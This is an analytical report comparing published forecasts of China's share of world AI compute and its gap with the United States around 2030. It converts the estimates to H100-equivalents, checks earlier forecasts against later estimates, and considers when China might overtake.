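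The feedback may be strongest in software. Developers who can't get enough Nvidia chips have a reason to make Chinese ones work, as Meituan did with LongCat 2.0. Memory shortages don't limit this progress, and compute totals measured in H100e wouldn't show it. The American Action Forum draws a similar lesson from Cold War export controls, which delayed the other side's technology but didn't block it.

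A forecaster can represent the dispute as a correlation between policy and domestic growth. In the extreme version of Huang's argument, enforcement causes the strong growth in Rhodium's table and sales cause the weak growth, so the American lead in 2030 is 5-fold under either policy. With no correlation, enforcement raises the lead from 3-fold to 5-fold if domestic growth is strong, or from 5-fold to 17-fold if it is weak. The evidence so far supports a weak correlation, with most of the effect coming late in the decade. Even in the extreme version, the lead in 2027 would be larger with enforcement, about 12-fold instead of 7-fold.

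## Forecasts of the share and of the gap with the United States compared

Published figures for China's position around 2030 run from about 1% of the world's AI compute to more than half. Most of that range arises because the figures measure different things. The lowest is a government target that China could meet without speeding up, and the highest is a forecast of demand. After conversion to H100e, forecasts of the share of compute that China would actually have around 2030 run from about 4% to 23%.

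### Two related forecasts of the world share

The AI Futures Project published a detailed forecast of China's share in April 2025, with separate figures for ownership and use. It estimated that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent together owned 9% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2024 and would own 8% at the end of 2027. To estimate China's share by use, it added half of the compute owned in the rest of the world. Much of that compute is in Malaysia and Singapore, where Chinese companies probably rent it or smuggle it into China. This puts China's share by use at 14% for 2024 and at 12% or 13% after that through 2027, when it amounts to about 12 to 13 million H100e out of 100 million.

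The 2027 figure doesn't follow from the same rule. In the forecast, the rest of the world owns only 5% by then, and adding half of that to the four companies' 8% gives 10.5%. Smuggling to other Chinese buyers, which the forecast mentions, may account for the difference. The world total is also growing faster than the AI Futures Project expected. If the current trend continues and the total reaches 137 million H100e at the end of 2027, China's 12 to 13 million would be about 9% of it.

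Europe 2031 projects that China's share of AI compute, measured in gigawatts, will rise from 11.5% in 2026 to about 15% in 2031, when the United States would have just under 70%, Europe 5% and all other countries 11%. The 15% comes from work that the AI Futures Project had not yet published, so it is more a partial update of the 2025 forecast than an independent estimate. The project's major publication since then, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), is no substitute because it presents a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence, and describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

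The 13% and 15% shares are in different units, so the increase from one to the other does not show a gain for China. If Chinese hardware stays as inefficient relative to everyone else's as it is now, 15% of gigawatts is about 6.5% of H100e (15 × 5 ÷ 11.5). The American lead would then be about 12-fold in H100e, compared with less than 5-fold in gigawatts.

Even 6.5% may be too high. Fifteen percent of 370 gigawatts is about 55 gigawatts. If the world's chips become 40% more efficient each year and China's keep pace, those 55 gigawatts would run about 120 million H100e. But SMIC can't match TSMC's newest processes. Cottier and Bye's figures imply that the chips at Huawei's Horinger campus use 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. If Chinese chips stayed at that level, and cooling and other overheads added a fifth, 55 gigawatts would run only 22 million H100e, or about 1% of the world total. Huawei's chips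 will surely improve somewhat, so the actual number should lie between these two estimates.

Europe 2031 also hints that China will rely little on imported chips. In its alternative scenario, Europe triples its share by 2031, largely by attracting American chips. This takes 9 percentage points from the United States but only 1.5 from China, because China is already separating its supply from the West's.

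### China's official target

In September 2026 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a five-year plan for the information and communications industry that calls for 9,800 exaFLOPS of "intelligent computing" capacity in 2030, up from 1,590 in 2025. This target is in a different unit, the exaFLOPS, which is 1,000 petaFLOPS.

The plan doesn't specify a number format, but its 2025 baseline matches the National Data Administration's total of 1.59 million petaFLOPS. Huanqiu's *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (2026), a Chinese news report on that agency's annual review, labels the total as 16-bit. At that precision, the official 2025 figure is equivalent to 1.6 million H100e, or 8% of the world total, and the 2030 target to about 9.9 million H100e.

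The government has published two more totals since. A Xinhua dispatch on the statistics bureau's website gives 2,185 exaFLOPS for June 2026, again at 16 bits, up 177% from a year earlier. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026) gives 2,592 exaFLOPS for September, up 146%. The first two rows below are calculated backwards from these totals and growth rates.

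| Date | Official capacity (exaFLOPS) | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 789 | 0.8 million |
| September 2025 | 1,054 | 1.1 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.2 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.6 million |
| 2030 target | 9,800 | 9.9 million |

China's official capacity grew almost 2.5-fold in the year to September 2026, while the world's grew 2.6-fold, so by this count China nearly held its share. But a third of China's growth came in the last quarter of 2025, when its total rose by half, and year-end reporting may explain part of that rise. From December 2025 to September 2026, Chinese capacity grew 63% while the world total roughly doubled, so China's share fell.

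The 1.55 million H100e added over the year looks about right, since it is close to the 1.7 million that Chinese designers and smugglers should together supply in 2026.

The ministry's target is better read as a minimum than as a forecast, because meeting it would be easy. China has to add about 7,200 exaFLOPS in a little over four years, or 1,700 a year, which is only 10% more than it added in the past year. Meeting the target would give China between 0.5% and 0.9% of the world's projected compute in 2030. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for Chinese memory, Huawei alone makes 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, more in one year than the ministry's target for all installed compute.

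The plan's budget is just as modest. TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) reports 3.8 trillion yuan of investment in information infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, compared with 3.7 trillion in the previous five years, according to the plan's table. At the exchange rate in the Henan provincial government's *China releases 5-year development plan for information, communications sector* (2026), the new investment is about $112 billion a year, which also has to cover mobile and fibre networks. Global spending on AI chips and data centres is close to $1 trillion in 2026.

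Xinhua also quotes Liu Wenqiang of the China Center for Information Industry Development, who expects the total to approach 10,000 exaFLOPS by 2030. His figure is so close to the ministry's that it is hardly separate evidence. Liu also expects running models to take up 85% of the capacity. That work often depends on memory bandwidth, where Chinese chips lag less than they do in arithmetic, so a total in exaFLOPS somewhat understates their capacity for it.

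An installed total can also overstate usable compute, because a city can meet a capacity target with chips that get little use. Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers* describes a policy of building moderately ahead of demand, with local government subsidies and more than 30 cities developing centres.

### Self-supply and demand

Morgan Stanley expects Chinese suppliers to provide about 76% of the AI processors used in China by 2030, up from 33% in 2024, according to Index.vn's *Morgan Stanley forecasts China will self-supply about 76% of AI GPU chips*. This is a share of China's own market, and China's share of the world market can easily move in the opposite direction.

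The 2026 estimates put supply from Chinese designers at about 1.15 million H100e and supply from smugglers at about 550,000. The table adds the H200 imports considered in Washington's rules or by its critics.

| H200s imported in 2026 | Self-supply, by compute | Share of the world's new compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 5.2% |
| 890,000 | 44% | 7.8% |
| 3 million | 24% | 14.2% |

China is most self-sufficient in the row where it has the least compute. If Beijing refused all foreign chips and stopped smuggling, self-supply would reach 100%, but China's share of global AI compute would fall to about 3.5%. Morgan Stanley's forecast is not very bold and may well come true. According to IDC, Nvidia accounted for 34% of the chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, so Chinese designers may already have had close to two-thirds by number.

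In *The Evolving Frontier of Future AI Demand*, a personal newsletter, Ding forecasts that China will account for more than half of the world's demand for AI compute by the end of the decade, up from 6% in mid-2025. This is the highest forecast, and Ding attributes the growth mostly to video generation and autonomous machines.

Ding's growth rates imply a share slightly below the forecast. If demand grows 150% a year in China and 79% worldwide, China's share would rise from 6% to about 38% by the end of 2030. The rates may start from a different base. The larger problem is that they are for demand rather than compute, and Chinese buyers already want far more chips than they can get.

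### The forecasts on a common basis

Grunewald's median forecast was that China would acquire the equivalent of 320,000 B300s in 2026, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. One B300 is about 2.5 H100e, which puts the median at about 800,000 H100e. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites the Institute for Progress's estimate that Huawei would make between 62,000 and 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026. IDC (2025) projected China's total capacity for 2028.

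The last column uses the world totals from the section on growth: 33 million H100e added in 2026, and a stock of 1.1 to 2.2 billion at the end of 2030. For Rhodium Group's ratios, it assumes that the United States has 70% of the world's compute. For IDC, it assumes 16-bit operations.

| Forecast | What it measures | Year | Imports assumed | Published result | Share of world H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
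| IDC, early 2025 | Capacity in China | 2028 | Not stated | 2,782 exaFLOPS | Under 1% |
| AI Futures Project, April 2025 | Compute China uses | 2027 | Smuggling and renting continue | 12–13% | 12–13% |
| Institute for Progress, cited by Feith | Huawei's output | 2026 | None counted | 62,000–160,000 B300-equivalents | 0.5–1.2% of new compute |
| Grunewald, after the H200 decision of December 2025 | Compute acquired | 2026 | Large H200 sales | 320,000 B300-equivalents | 2.4% of new compute |
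| Europe 2031, 2026 | Gigawatts | 2031 | Few | 15% | About 6.5% |
| Ministry target, September 2026 | Capacity in China | 2030 | Not stated | 9,800 exaFLOPS | 0.5–0.9% |
| Rhodium Group, December 2026 | US lead over compute available to Chinese firms | 2030 | From open renting to strict enforcement | 3× to 17× | 4–23% |
| Morgan Stanley | Domestic share of China's market | 2030 | About a quarter of the market | 76% | Not convertible |
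| Ding | Share of world demand | 2030 | Not applicable | Over 50% | Not convertible |

Converting the forecasts to H100e also shows which ones would be hard to meet with the available chips. If the United States holds 70% of 1.1 billion H100e in 2030, a 5-fold lead leaves Chinese companies with about 154 million. Rhodium's 5-fold lead assumes strict enforcement and strong growth at Chinese factories, so nearly all of the 154 million would have to be made in China. Huawei's 12 to 18 million in Epoch AI's optimistic case falls far short of that, even with several good years before 2030 and chips from other designers. Rhodium must either expect American compute to grow much more slowly, measure compute differently, or assume extremely high growth in Chinese production.

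The 17-fold US lead implies that China would have about 45 million H100e, a large but conceivable amount. Europe 2031 forecasts a 6.5% share for China, which would require about 70 million H100e at the end of 2030, probably more than Chinese factories could produce alone.

### Why the forecasts differ

The choice of unit and the definition of "Chinese" matter most in figures for 2025 or 2026. By 2030, the other causes matter about as much. The table shows the factor by which each cause can change China's estimated share.

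| Cause | 2025 or 2026 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit: gigawatts or H100e | 2.3× | 2.3×, or more if Chinese chips fall further behind in efficiency |
| What counts as Chinese | 2.4× | Depends on whether renting survives |
| Imports and access | 1.5× | 1.7× to 3.4× |
| Memory for Chinese chips | 1.3× | 3× |
| Growth of the world total | 1.3× | 2× |

The first two causes, which chips are counted and in what unit, can produce different estimates from the same data. An analyst who counts only chips bought openly from the largest vendors, in H100e, gets about 5%. Another who adds smuggled and rented chips and those from smaller Chinese designers, and measures in gigawatts, gets about 20%. Rented chips account for the largest part of the difference due to definition. King calculates that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could already be raising China's compute by more than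 60%.

In the imports row, the factor of 1.5 for 2026 is the difference between importing no H200s and importing the full quota. The 2030 figures come from Rhodium's two policy paths, which also cover renting, so they overlap with the row above and the factors can't simply be multiplied.

Memory has a small effect in 2026 because Huawei still has a stock of foreign memory. Without stockpiled or smuggled memory, the year's figure would be about 1.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e) instead of 1.7 million. By 2030, the most realistic and most optimistic scenarios for Chinese high-bandwidth memory differ by a factor of three.

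Unlike the other causes, growth of the world total changes China's share without changing what Chinese developers can train. It has much less effect on forecasts of the American lead if American and Chinese compute grow faster together.

### How earlier forecasts have done

Several forecasts for 2025 and 2026 can now be checked, at least against later estimates, though 2026 isn't quite over.

| Forecast | Predicted | Later estimate | Later estimate ÷ prediction |
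|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department: Ascends made in 2025 | At most 200,000 | About 800,000 | 4 |
| Huawei's reported target: Ascend 910s in 2025 | 400,000 | About 800,000 | 2 |
| IDC: capacity in China in 2025 | 1,037 exaFLOPS | 1,590 exaFLOPS | 1.5 |
| AI Futures Project: compute China uses, end of 2025 | About 2.4 million H100e | 2.8 million | 1.2 |
| Grunewald: H200s imported in 2026 | About 480,000 | About 40,000 | 0.1 |
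| Grunewald: Ascends made in China in 2026 | About 200,000 H100e | 880,000 | 4.4 |
| Grunewald: all compute acquired in 2026 | 800,000 H100e | About 1.7 million | 2.1 |

The Commerce Department's mid-2025 ceiling on chip production is the best-known forecast that proved wrong. But if the department counted only chips made entirely in China, the ceiling was unlikely to be exceeded and nearly useless, because Chinese factories made hardly any high-bandwidth memory in 2025.

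Other estimates were also too low. Blablová and Rahman cited the reported target of 400,000, and McGuire treated that number as the highest public estimate as late as December 2025. McGuire's deliberately aggressive case of 800,000 turned out to be accurate.

Grunewald expected about 60% of the compute China acquired in 2026 to come from H200s, 25% from Ascends, and the rest from smuggled chips and Ascends made illegally abroad. The forecast was sensible given American policy, but Beijing kept most of the H200s out.

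An error that large should have made the total far too high, but it came out too low because everything else was bigger than expected. Grunewald thought a memory shortage would hold back the Ascends. The shortage did occur, but Huawei worked around it with the 950PR and the last of its foreign stock. Smuggling also seems to have supplied several times as much as forecast. The later estimate of 1.7 million H100e is just above the 90% interval's upper bound of 1.5 million.

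IDC had raised its forecast of annual growth in Chinese capacity through 2028 from 34% to 46%, but even the higher rate was too low. By September 2026, the official total had reached 93% of IDC's forecast for 2028, and it will probably pass that figure around the end of the year. The ministry's target implies growth of 44% a year from 2025, close to IDC's revised rate.

The AI Futures Project's forecast has been the most accurate so far. It implies about 5 million H100e in Chinese use at the end of 2026. Adding the 1.7 million for 2026 to ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million gives 4.5 million, before any growth in renting. China's share will still be below 13%, because the world total has exceeded the forecast. The forecast for the end of 2027 looks much harder to meet, because China would have to add about 8 million H100e in one year, when Huawei's output may not grow at all.

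Apart from the H200s, every forecast in the table was too low. Doubling today's forecasts to correct for this would be a mistake, because much of the error came from foreign dies and memory that Huawei can use only once. It is better to assume that any single bottleneck will be less limiting than it looks for a year or two.

Forecasts of the ratio of Huawei's output to American output have held up better than forecasts of the totals. The Institute for Progress's figures put Huawei at about 1% to 2% of American output in 2026, and later estimates put it a little under 3%. Huawei's output was at least twice the forecast, but American output was also almost twice what was forecast.

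### Whether China could overtake the United States after 2030

None of the forecasts of installed compute puts China ahead by 2030. The AI Futures Project argues that compute keeps the United States ahead through 2028, with Chinese AI three to six months behind, because the best chips come from TSMC, which depends on equipment from America and its allies. This argument may no longer hold soon after 2030, when China may have working EUV machines and America may be struggling to power its data centres. A large American lead in 2030 is therefore compatible with a serious chance that China overtakes later.

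China has recovered from being cut off before. Brookings' *Ball game's over* describes how Huawei, after losing access to American technology, returned in September 2023 with a phone containing a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC. A phone processor is much easier to make than a large AI chip, but few outsiders expected SMIC to make either so soon.

How long China would need to overtake the United States depends on the American lead in 2030 and on how much faster China's stock of compute grows after that. The table assumes that the American stock grows 1.6-fold a year. Europe 2031's 1.25-fold yearly growth in power would allow roughly that rate if chips became a little under 30% more efficient each year.

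| American lead at the end of 2030 | China's stock grows 2-fold a year | 2.4-fold | 3.2-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 7 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| 12× | 11 years | 6 years | 4 years |

The growth rate in the middle column is close to that of China's official capacity in the past year. At that pace, China would overtake the United States between 2034 and 2037. But growing 2.4-fold requires far more new compute from a base of 64 million H100e than from 2.6 million. China would have 64 million in 2030 if the American lead were 12-fold, and would then have to add about 90 million in 2031, at least five times what Huawei makes in 2030 in the optimistic case.

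EUV machines could eventually make that possible, but China would need a large fleet of its own, enough memory for the extra processors, and several years to learn to use the machines well. It therefore seems possible in the mid-2030s, but the early 2030s seem too soon.

China would close the gap faster if American growth slowed. If power shortages stopped growth in the United States, a Chinese stock that doubled every year would close a 5-fold gap in a little over two years and a 12-fold gap in about three and a half. But Nvidia would probably sell the chips elsewhere, so China could overtake the United States without gaining much of the world total. A halt to production in Taiwan would raise China's share of new compute more, because it would stop most of the world's supply of advanced AI chips while SMIC kept producing them.

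China's stock of AI compute might overtake that of the United States with little warning. If the US stock grew 1.6-fold a year and China's 2.4-fold, China would start adding more compute each year than the United States only about a year before its total stock became larger.
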